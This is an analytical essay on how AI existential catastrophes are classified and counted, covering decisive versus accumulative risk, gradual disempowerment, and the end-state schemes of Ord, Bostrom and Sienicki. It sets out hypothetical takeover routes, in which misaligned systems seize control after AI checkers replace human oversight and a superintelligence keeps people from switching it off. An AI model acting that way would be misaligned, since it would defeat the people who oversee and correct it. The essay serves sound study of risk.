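# Decisive, accumulative and hybrid AI existential risk: how catastrophes are classified and counted

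## What an existential catastrophe is, and what it takes to count one

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity, or that leaves people alive but permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. Possible causes include artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change. Researchers who study the AI case classify catastrophes by pathway or by end state. A pathway is the causal sequence that leads to the disaster, such as an abrupt takeover by AI systems or a slow build-up of smaller harms. An end state is humanity's lasting condition afterwards, whether extinct, collapsed, or alive without any real say over its future. Simple scenarios are easy to classify either way, but a scenario in which years of slow erosion allow an abrupt takeover to succeed is harder. Anyone adding up probabilities then has to decide whether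 to count that outcome in one category, in two or in none.

### The event

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excluded global disasters from which humanity could recover, however horrible, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years. Toby Ord's later, shorter version is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis in *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord need not mention extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something closer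 to "Earth-originating intelligent life".

The category therefore includes much besides extinction. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence, a totalitarian regime that advanced technology makes permanent, and climate change that permanently leaves the Earth able to support far fewer people. She also tests the role of permanence with an admittedly unrealistic case. A sadist creates an astronomical number of tormented people in this century, more than the total expected to live after 2200. Then the sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants and life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, so anyone who wants to reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for futures that stay ruined needs a condition of permanence to exclude this case.

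### A case with a slow half and a fast half

Suppose that over several years companies and governments hand the job of checking AI systems to other AI systems. They start with code review, because AI reviewers are quicker and catch more bugs. They then hand over safety testing, the monitoring of systems already in use, and finally decisions about which alarms need a human's attention. The engineers who used to do this work move to other jobs, and eventually few people could do it by hand. At this point nobody has died and nothing has collapsed. Then misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, seize control within days. The AI checkers fail to stop them, although the safeguards in place some years earlier would have, and people never regain control.

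The slow half doesn't require anyone to be malicious or stupid. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe that individually reasonable acts of delegation can together weaken the institutions people use to challenge and revise decisions. They add that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the power to overrule or replace the systems they rely on.

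Is this hybrid case one catastrophe or two? And is it a gradual one or an abrupt one?

How we define an existential catastrophe affects when we say it happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to rule out rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. Bostrom's definition dates the catastrophe to when the regime locked itself in, while a definition that covers only extinction dates it to the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the earlier date is right, because most of the damage came with the lock-in, and after that something was going to finish humanity off.

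The same test works on the hybrid case. If people could still have taken back the job of checking on the day before the takeover, humanity's potential was vulnerable but intact, and the takeover is the catastrophe. If nobody had the skill or authority left to do it, and a takeover was only a matter of time, the catastrophe had already happened at some point in the quiet years, and the takeover plays the same role as the supervolcano.

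The example is harder to classify if the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this meets Bostrom's definition, because the loss may or may not turn out to be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average worth of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. If a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1%, the regime's arrival cuts expected value from 100 to 1. Losing the last hope of escape then cuts it from 1 to 0. Each event destroys all or nearly all of the expected value left at the time, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord count two existential catastrophes. Because the second loss is only about a hundredth the size of the first, the number of catastrophes under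 this definition is a poor guide to how much value has been lost.

On the same definition, the hybrid case contains two catastrophes only if the years of delegation had already destroyed a large fraction of expected value. Whether they had depends on how likely a disaster had become by the end of those years. "Large" is also vague. Greaves suggests a threshold of 90% but finds 50% reasonable too, and a 60% loss would qualify only under the lower threshold.

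There is a further doubt about whether a slow decline is an event at all. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", as opposed to a combination of events that is bad in sum. On that usage the delegation cannot be the catastrophe unless some one moment in it was decisive. Greaves discusses a definition that is more welcoming to slow processes. It compares the objective chances at two dates, and an existential catastrophe has occurred between them if expected value has dropped by a large enough fraction. Compare the start of a bad decade with its end and the loss may well be large enough; compare any Monday in it with the following Tuesday and it probably isn't. (Greaves herself leans towards a version based on evidence instead of objective chances, because it is unclear which level of scientific description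 should supply the chances.)

She also distinguishes causing a catastrophe from being one. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, and through an unpredictable chain of consequences this leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. It would be odd to call that help an existential catastrophe. One remedy is to require a reasonably predictable link between the event and the loss. The delegation of checks is hard to classify under this requirement. No single contract to automate a safety test looks like a catastrophe, but the link between dismantling safeguards and suffering the harms they were meant to prevent is fairly predictable.

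On Greaves's preferred reading, an existential catastrophe can happen before people find out about it, and finding out is not itself the catastrophe. In her example, AI technology has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner core knows this and everyone else still has hope. The day the public learns the truth is terrible, but the catastrophe happened earlier. Likewise, an audit showing that the AI checkers had been missing things for years would be evidence that control had been lost before the audit.

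### What "two risks" can mean

An existential catastrophe is an event, and existential risk is the chance that it happens. The two are easy to confuse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a low estimated chance of survival is not extinction, and a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible.

"Risk" has other meanings. Kasirzadeh lists four, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates the same four with smoking and accidents. A risk can be an unwanted event, as when we call lung cancer one of the major risks smokers face. It can be the cause of such an event, as when we call smoking the most important health risk in industrialised countries. It can be a probability, as when someone puts the risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life at about 50%. It can also be the probability of an event multiplied by its severity.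 In Kasirzadeh's example, a language model has a 1% chance of giving incorrect medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the risk is $5,000 per consultation. Risk analysts adopted this last meaning after an American study of reactor safety in 1975, and some now regard it as the only correct one. The encyclopedia adds a fifth meaning from decision theory, a choice made with known probabilities, which doesn't affect counting.

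Kasirzadeh uses "risk" to mean a cause, though she allows that the other senses could be equally valid. In this sense, a smoker who also worked with asbestos has run two risks but may get only one lung cancer. Her "two types" of AI risk, the decisive and the accumulative, are two causal routes, one abrupt and one slow, to the same kind of event. Someone who adds them together as probabilities is using "risk" in a different sense and hasn't checked whether a single catastrophe can have both causes.

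### Counting house fires

Suppose a homeowner puts off rewiring for thirty years, until a power surge makes the old insulation fail and the house burns down. The neglect and the surge both helped to cause this one fire, though the surge would probably have done nothing to a house with sound wiring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about inflammable materials in industry. While the hazard remains, an unforeseen trigger can set it off, so safety engineers prefer removing the hazard to guarding against sparks.

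A larger version of this example is an invented town of 10,000 houses that has 40 house fires in a year. Investigators sort the fires by what contributed to them.

| | Surge contributed | No surge |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected wiring contributed | 20 | 10 |
| Wiring played no part | 4 | 6 |

Suppose a town had 40 fires, and an insurer keeps one file for "neglected wiring" and another for "surge". The wiring file has 30 fires and the surge file has 24, which adds up to 54 because 20 fires are in both. Categories are mutually exclusive when no case can fall into more than one of them, so the insurer's categories are not. They are also not exhaustive. Categories are exhaustive when every case falls into at least one, and the 6 fires that began with frying pans and candles are in neither file.

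The addition rule repairs the overlap. For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

In the town, 30 + 24 − 20 = 34 fires involved old wiring, a surge or both. For a house picked at random, the probability is 0.30% + 0.24% − 0.20% = 0.34%. The University of Illinois' *Multi-event Probability* subtracts the overlap "to avoid double counting". Adding the two probabilities gives the right answer only when A and B cannot both happen, since the subtracted term is then zero.

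A partition is a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive categories, so every case falls into exactly one. The four cells of the table form a partition, and 20 + 10 + 4 + 6 gives 40. The insurer could also get a partition with a filing rule. Filing every fire under its earliest cause gives 30 wiring fires, 4 surge fires and 6 others. Filing by latest cause gives 10 wiring fires, 24 surge fires and 6 others. Both rules give the right total, but surges account for a tenth of the town's fires under the first and three-fifths under the second. Sorting by damage (houses destroyed, houses repairable) would give yet another partition, and adding its figures to the figures for causes would make no sense.

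Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. P(B given A) equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Suppose the surge reached 500 of the town's houses, 100 with neglected wiring and 400 with sound wiring, and fire broke out in 20 of the houses with neglected wiring and 4 of the others. Given a surge, the probability of a fire was 20% with neglected wiring and 1% with sound wiring. The overall probability, 24 out of 500 or 4.8%, is an average that describes neither kind of house. Similarly, in the hybrid case, how dangerous an attempted takeover is depends on the state of the safeguards against it.

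Multiplying P(A) by P(B) gives the overlap only if the two events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. In the town, multiplying 0.30% by 0.24% would predict less than a tenth of a fire with both causes, but 20 fires had both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same error in a factory with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire in the hall can destroy them all. Sienicki and Sienicki worry that essential institutions relying on shared AI models may fail together. AI checkers built on the same model as the systems they check would be an example.

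Sienicki and Sienicki apply this arithmetic to existential risk directly. They treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as end states that may overlap, so the total is the probability that at least one of them occurs, and not the sum of three separate figures. They then partition that total by asking whether a civilisation-scale disaster, which they call C, took place. With E for an existential outcome,

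P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The "not C" term covers cases such as a slow, permanent loss of human influence without a disaster. They insist that anyone who drops the term must openly assume that such cases have zero probability.

Once C is defined, the hybrid case falls into exactly one of these two branches, so it is counted once. A scheme with only "gradual" and "abrupt" categories has no such place for it unless someone adds a category for both or a rule for which cause takes precedence. Even when a partition's branches are disjoint, the mechanisms that lead to them may interact, as Sienicki and Sienicki note of their own partition.

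## Sorting catastrophes by how they come about: decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, could cause one through "abrupt large-scale events". Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and carry on, until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

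Kasirzadeh is responding partly to a split among people who worry about AI. Some study superintelligence, while others study social harms such as biased decisions, deepfakes, surveillance and job losses. In 2023 the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from those of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh answers that some of these social harms, though not all, could add up to an existential catastrophe.

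### One source or many

Kasirzadeh compares the two routes using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a network affect one another. The decisive route has a single source. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. Computing power helps with that, so the superintelligence acquires some, which makes it better at acquiring more. A growing population of predators eventually runs short of prey, but Kasirzadeh sees no similar limit on this cycle. The superintelligence also has a reason to keep people from switching it off. Because factories, power grids and markets are all connected, the effects soon reach everything.

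In the accumulative route, the disruption comes from many AI systems, none of which poses an immediate existential threat alone. Each system disrupts certain parts of society, and the disruption spreads along particular connections instead of everywhere at once. Where the effects of several systems meet, they make each other worse. Society can correct the early disruptions, but each one leaves it a little less able to correct the next. The accumulative route therefore differs from the decisive one in where the disruption comes from, how it spreads and how it develops. A superintelligence's effects accelerate in one direction from the start, while accumulating harms can take years to become dangerous.

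In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh takes decisive risks to come from agents with centralised control over some means of destruction, and gives nuclear war as an example. Kasirzadeh's definition doesn't require centralised control, so the two can classify the same event differently. For example, when thousands of trading programs react to one another and crash a market within minutes, the event is abrupt but nobody controls it. Kasirzadeh also uses nuclear weapons to illustrate accumulative risk, because each addition to the stockpiles raises the danger slightly. Both uses of the example are right, since the classification depends on whether one is describing the build-up, which takes decades, or the war, which could be over in a day.

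Vredenburgh adds that risk can accumulate even when harm does not. Each decision to deploy a slightly more advanced system may raise the probability of an abrupt catastrophe too little to justify stopping that deployment, but together the decisions raise it a great deal. Conditions need not get visibly worse beforehand. She also argues that, on the accumulative hypothesis, if some technical barrier kept AI from ever becoming superintelligent, it would rule out the paperclip maximiser, but society could still suffer a catastrophe from relying on many ordinary AI systems at once.

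### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after its components: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. People in this scenario rely on AI assistants for decisions and company, and even their mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

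Personalised propaganda has made so much information unreliable that rational public debate is almost impossible. The assistants adapt their persuasion to each person's responses, and each success makes the next attempt easier. Fake documents look real, and a message from a friend may be an imitation. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids and communications, and each attack is slightly more sophisticated than the last. Private laboratories with minimal expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted mass surveillance once associated with authoritarian states, and citizens censor themselves in case someone is watching. AI profiling also unfairly singles out some citizens.

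The economy is also in poor shape. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and few of the promised new ones have appeared because AI systems handle even their own maintenance. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to fund it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. An American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one run separate technological and financial systems and use AI to wage economic war on each other. Automated trading makes markets more volatile.

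Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits critical power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services, and already unstable markets collapse. Protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order together. AI errors that were minor in calmer conditions become serious and spread to healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Recovery becomes extremely difficult, and the collapse may be irreversible.

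The scenario shows convincingly why a society in this condition would cope badly with a blackout, but it is a less convincing example of a small shock causing a fragile society to collapse. Kasirzadeh suggests in her introduction that a "modest perturbation" could be enough, but the trigger in her scenario is an attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. She also describes this attack as the culmination of the earlier cyberattacks, so anyone estimating the scenario's probability can't treat the erosion and the trigger as independent.

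### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers two objections to her hypothesis. One is that civilisations have collapsed before, and historians don't equate those collapses with human extinction or irreversible ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation. COVID-19, for example, started in one region and quickly disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world. A collapse in one sector or region could now have similarly rapid global effects.

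This reply addresses how far a collapse would spread, but the objection is also about how long it would last. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe* lists scope and duration as separate conditions, and a collapse must meet both to count as existential. The pandemic is an awkward example of a lasting collapse, since most of what it disrupted was working again within a few years.

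One could add to the reply that after a worldwide collapse, survivors would have no neighbours to learn from. When a civilisation collapsed in the past, people elsewhere kept their crops, books and crafts, and the survivors' descendants could borrow from them. Recovery would be slower without such neighbours, but the survivors would still have libraries, tools and plenty of scrap metal, and Kasirzadeh gives no reason why they couldn't rebuild over several centuries. Parts of her scenario might provide a reason. A war with AI weapons could do lasting damage, but she mentions it only as a possibility, and the pathogens from the private laboratories play no part after the power fails. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, which MISTER supports much better.

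The other objection is that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful, because nobody could track how so many small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage, because once researchers accept that harms interact, they can monitor critical thresholds, look for early signs of instability and test their ideas in simulations. This is a good reason to want such monitoring, but it doesn't show that it would work, and she doesn't say how to find the thresholds.

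Vredenburgh has a more practical suggestion from banking. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate how a portfolio would hold up under a sudden shock. These tests let a regulator measure weakness without predicting what the shock will be. Researchers would still have to develop an equivalent for society's vulnerability to AI. If they succeeded, the second objection would be much weaker, but the first would remain, because even a perfect early-warning system has no bearing on whether a society could recover from collapse.

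### Two meanings of "decisive"

The word "decisive" can mean either "sudden" or "settling the outcome." A chess player can lose suddenly through one blunder or gradually through forty slightly weak moves, but either way, the outcome is settled.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks by their outcome, the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and sets no limit on how long the disaster may take to happen.

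Kasirzadeh nevertheless presents him as a supporter of the abrupt picture, on the strength of his remark that a catastrophe is a single decisive event. In the same passage he goes on to say that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, "the point where we failed". (Her page reference can't be right. She cites page 20 of a chapter that Ord wrote for a United Nations report, but the chapter runs from page 106 to page 111, and page 20 of *The Precipice* is about how long humanity might survive.)

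We fail at the point after which we can no longer succeed, and a slow process can have such a point, even though the phrase "a single decisive event" sounds like a claim about suddenness. Ord's treatment of climate change fits this reading, since he dates the catastrophe to the time when people all but lock it in, as he and Cotton-Barratt did with the totalitarian regime they discussed.

If "decisive" means that an event settles humanity's fate, every existential catastrophe is decisive, because it involves permanent loss by definition. An unrecoverable collapse at the end of MISTER would be decisive. A slow loss of human control would also become decisive once people could no longer reverse it, even if nobody could date that moment. Decisive and accumulative risk are therefore distinct only if "decisive" means sudden.

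Ord does expect the catastrophes that new technologies bring to be sudden. He contrasts nuclear weapons, which carry a small risk of sudden catastrophe, with climate change, a gradual process in which the small effects of everyone's choices add up. Kasirzadeh quotes this contrast and says that nobody has made the point about existential risks from AI. But Ord applies it to AI in his next paragraph, where he predicts that emerging threats will be more like nuclear weapons, with sudden breakthroughs and a small number of actors, and names biotechnology and AI as the two technologies that especially concern him. This is a forecast about technology, and his definition does not depend on it being right.

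Some existential catastrophes might involve no sudden event. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives the example of "desired dystopias", in which many of the people alive at the time favour what happens. Ord's examples include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one where people deliberately replace themselves with something they didn't realise was much less valuable. Such a catastrophe would cause no spike in deaths or economic damage, and perhaps nobody living through it would recognise it as a catastrophe.

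### Losing influence while everything keeps working

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that could happen without the economy or the state breaking down. Its starting point is that institutions serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, partly because institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. Institutions therefore have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, much of that reason disappears.

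In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People mostly earn money by producing things for other people, and their spending then guides what companies produce. If AI does the work, workers lose their wages, much of their influence as customers, and the ability to threaten a strike. Competition pushes firms to automate, since a firm that has people check every decision will be slower than one that leaves the decisions to AI. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years might look reassuring.

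Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may stay rich, living on investments or government payments, while a growing share of economic activity is unrelated to what they want. In the absolute case, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy grows quickly. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

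Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideologies that badly harmed their followers tended to disappear when those followers' communities failed, which limited how destructive an ideology could become. That limit weakens once AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from 2023, when a volatile and sometimes hostile character calling itself Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce Sydney-like behaviour in another company's model. The harm was small, but Sydney spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it so easily.

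Governments have needed people to pay taxes and to staff the police, the army and the courts. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and citizens can revolt as a last resort. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to today's rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenues and can be less responsive to their citizens. If AI profits supplied the revenue and AI surveillance could stop unrest before it grew, people might keep voting in elections that decided very little.

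Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to restrain the economy, or on a healthy culture to restrain the state, can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. This protects people's living standards but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and changing public opinion.

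How much of this argument a reader accepts depends on why they think institutions look after people. Modern states support pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight, so usefulness can't be the whole explanation. But pensioners vote, their children pay taxes, and today's workers expect to grow old, so states still have practical reasons to support them. We have not yet seen how a society treats its citizens when hardly any of them are useful to it. Kulveit and colleagues likewise write that the importance of institutions' dependence on people is hard to recognise because we have never seen its absence.

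Unlike MISTER, their argument gives a reason to think the loss would be permanent. The people who would want to reverse it would no longer have the wages, meaningful votes or ability to revolt that they would need to do so.

### With and without a trigger

An accumulative catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh defines it, needs a triggering event, but gradual disempowerment does not. Kulveit and colleagues argue that many small shifts could be enough, without a sudden advance in AI or a deliberate grab for power. Gradual disempowerment may make an abrupt takeover easier, but their argument doesn't rely on one. Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario also involves criminals misusing AI, systems malfunctioning and infrastructure failing, whereas in gradual disempowerment each AI system may do exactly what its users ask, and GDP may rise every year.

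Taken literally, the decisive and accumulative hypotheses leave out gradual disempowerment, which isn't abrupt and doesn't involve a trigger that brings about a collapse. Kasirzadeh says that other pathways may exist, so this is a problem only for people who use her two hypotheses as a complete list. An analyst could fix it by dropping the trigger from the definition of accumulative risk. The wider category would then cover both slow accounts, although they have different warning signs. Someone watching for fragile power grids and volatile markets could miss gradual disempowerment entirely. Kulveit and colleagues would instead track things like AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

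### Would people let it happen?

In both slow accounts, people fail for years to stop a process that is taking away their jobs and influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He objects that the feedback in both accounts is "exclusively" positive, meaning that a change leads to more of the same, as when panic selling lowers prices and causes more panic. Harm leads to more harm, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Neither account includes negative feedback, in which a change sets off something that counteracts it, as when a room warms up and the thermostat turns off the heating. He regards both accounts as technologically deterministic, meaning that technology drives social change while people look on.

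Jedlička gives several examples of people resisting new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than their predecessors. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or their autonomy to it. He also expects the outcome to vary by region, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

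The word "exclusively" is too strong for Kasirzadeh. She explains the zigzag line in her diagram of accumulating risk as potential local recoveries, and in a footnote she discusses the threshold at which negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. Her paper also includes conflict, as citizens resist surveillance, crowds riot and rival blocs fight an economic war. But governments respond to the resistance with more surveillance, and the riots add to the chaos after the blackout. A narrower version of Jedlička's complaint therefore holds: Kasirzadeh allows for negative feedback in principle, but in her scenario opposition never slows the catastrophe.

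The charge fits Kulveit and colleagues less well, because they discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. Decision-makers who resist automation are eventually replaced by those who don't. A state with advanced AI might predict protests and shut them down. Laws that limit AI's influence reduce profits, and the bigger the loss, the stronger the incentive to get around them, so such laws will probably work only temporarily. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a clear case of negative feedback, in which societies develop "cultural antibodies" to new dangers, as they slowly did with spam and online radicalisation. But AI may change culture faster than the antibodies can form. Later in his paper, Jedlička makes the milder claim that Kulveit and colleagues discuss conflict only peripherally and assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would prevent revolution.

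Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Until the police are automated, a government can't rely on machines to put down a revolt. It still needs taxpayers and soldiers, strikes still hurt, and the argument that people have lost their leverage doesn't yet apply. Jedlička's criticism is most persuasive for this period, provided that people notice the problem early enough. They might not if wages are rising. Vredenburgh describes how people missed a growing problem in banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile.

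People can also act on what they expect before they have lost anything. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by people anticipating a technological singularity, the hypothetical threshold at which AI transforms the world. If enough people believed the threshold was near, their reaction could redirect AI development or even prevent the breakthrough they feared.

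But resistance doesn't always work. Jedlička admits that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and he thinks a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. Regional differences may not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt any forecast of a single smooth decline, but he doesn't show that the total risk is lower, because some of the futures he adds include violent conflict within or between states. These futures also make slow catastrophes harder to classify, since a revolt or a war would put an abrupt event in the middle of a gradual decline.

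## Sorting catastrophes by how they end: extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Classifying by end state avoids having to decide whether such an interrupted decline was gradual or abrupt, because only humanity's lasting condition counts.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes into three outcomes according to "which aspects of our future get locked in". Extinction leaves no humans, and an unrecoverable collapse leaves humans without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, both remain, but civilisation is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. Each catastrophe fits exactly one of these outcomes, depending on whether any humans remain and, if so, whether civilisation does too.

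Speed doesn't affect this classification, since Ord sets no limit on how long a catastrophe may take. Even when a sudden disaster starts the process, fully reaching any of the three outcomes might take years, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*.

AI makes the question about civilisation harder to answer. Suppose AI systems run a thriving industrial economy while the remaining people live as hunter-gatherers in a reserve. This is a dystopia if the machines' civilisation counts, but a collapse if only a human civilisation does. Ord's wording doesn't specify which counts, so two people using the same three categories could classify the same future differently.

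### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom proposed an earlier scheme in 2002, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". The scheme relies on the idea of posthumanity, a possible future society in which people have used technology to become beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives.

| Category | Outcome | Speed |
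|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct | Relatively sudden |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Any |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arises, but in a very narrow form compared with what is possible and desirable | Any |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then loses all or nearly all of what we value | Gradual |

Two of the four definitions therefore include speed as well as outcome. Speed alone decides the category in one of Bostrom's examples, in which hostile aliens conquer our descendants in the distant future. Human civilisation might span galaxies by then, so the conquest would take a long time, and he calls it a whimper "rather than a bang". If the same aliens conquered a single planet, it would presumably be a bang.

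Bostrom's categories mix speed with outcome, which leaves a gap. If fertility declined for centuries until nobody was left, and posthumanity never arose, the catastrophe would fit none of them. It would be too slow for a bang, it wouldn't be a crunch because human life wouldn't continue, and the other two categories require posthumanity. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility, but he leaves it off his list of bangs because he thinks it unlikely, not because it is gradual. The slow economic displacement that Kulveit and colleagues think could end in extinction would also fit none of the categories, unless the AI systems that replace people count as posthumanity.

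For abrupt AI takeovers, the category depends on what the AI does with its power. Bostrom's bangs include a superintelligence that turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. His shrieks include a superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. In a footnote he considers one that holds humanity back indefinitely and is too limited to count as posthumanity itself. (The footnote asks whether this is a "whimper", but it belongs to the section on crunches and a whimper needs a posthuman civilisation, so he probably meant "crunch".)

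Bostrom describes a "direct" way to estimate humanity's chances, which is to give each type of disaster a probability and subtract the sum from one. This works only if no future fits two categories, and the giant calculator scenario might. If the superintelligence running the calculator counts as intelligent life that originated on Earth, then such life has not gone extinct, and the scenario looks more like a shriek than a bang.

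### Before and after technological maturity

A decade later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) replaced these categories with four that don't mention speed. They depend on technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches it in a way that wastes most of the possible value and cannot be corrected. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it in good shape, but later developments permanently ruin its prospects.

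Bostrom treats Ord's unrecoverable collapse as one kind of permanent stagnation. Progress could also flatten out for good, or civilisation could collapse and recover in an endless cycle. Bostrom finds the cycle hard to explain, because its cause would have to destroy civilisation every time without killing everyone, whatever people had learned from the previous collapse. He also thinks that a civilisation would probably rebuild after a single collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one has to explain why it wouldn't. In 2002 he suggested one possible reason: we may already have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals.

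By "humanity", Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, not just the species *Homo sapiens*. One of his examples of flawed realisation is a future in which machines without conscious experience replace biological intelligence, leaving a rich world that no one experiences. All the humans could be dead in this future, which would make it extinction in Ord's scheme. Two analysts who agree about what AI will do could therefore report different probabilities of "extinction" if one uses Bostrom's scheme and the other uses Ord's.

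The 2012 scheme is closer to a pure classification by end state, but it still depends partly on how the end state came about. Suppose a mature civilisation flourishes for a while and then falls into permanent ruin. If it was doomed from the start, for example because rival factions were bound to split it apart, Bostrom calls this an "ephemeral" kind of flawed realisation. If its prospects were good and hostile aliens then arrived, he calls it subsequent ruination, even though the ruins could be identical.

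He also points out that extinction and stagnation are descriptive categories, while the other two require a judgement about value. Classifying disempowerment can require such a judgement. If AI systems reach technological maturity and people have no say in what happens next, whether the future is "dismally" flawed depends on what the AI systems do with it and on how valuable human control is in itself.

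### Three endpoints that overlap

Sienicki and Sienicki give human influence its own category. They describe a future by whether humans survive, whether they have enough civilisational capacity, and whether they have meaningful agency, meaning a practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change how AI is used. Each can fail permanently, which gives three endpoints:

- Human extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. A disaster that kills billions doesn't qualify, and neither does one that leaves a few survivors who can't have children, until the last of them dies.
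- Irreversible civilisational collapse means the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable human civilisation. Recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technology.
- Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic way to regain it. People may still be numerous, healthy and well off.

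The endpoints overlap, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. Extinction ends human civilisation. It also ends human agency, since no one is left to challenge decisions, with one possible exception: people might leave behind a plan for AI systems to carry out, and in a sense humanity would then still be directing events. A collapse that leaves a few scattered survivors may also leave them without any long-term influence.

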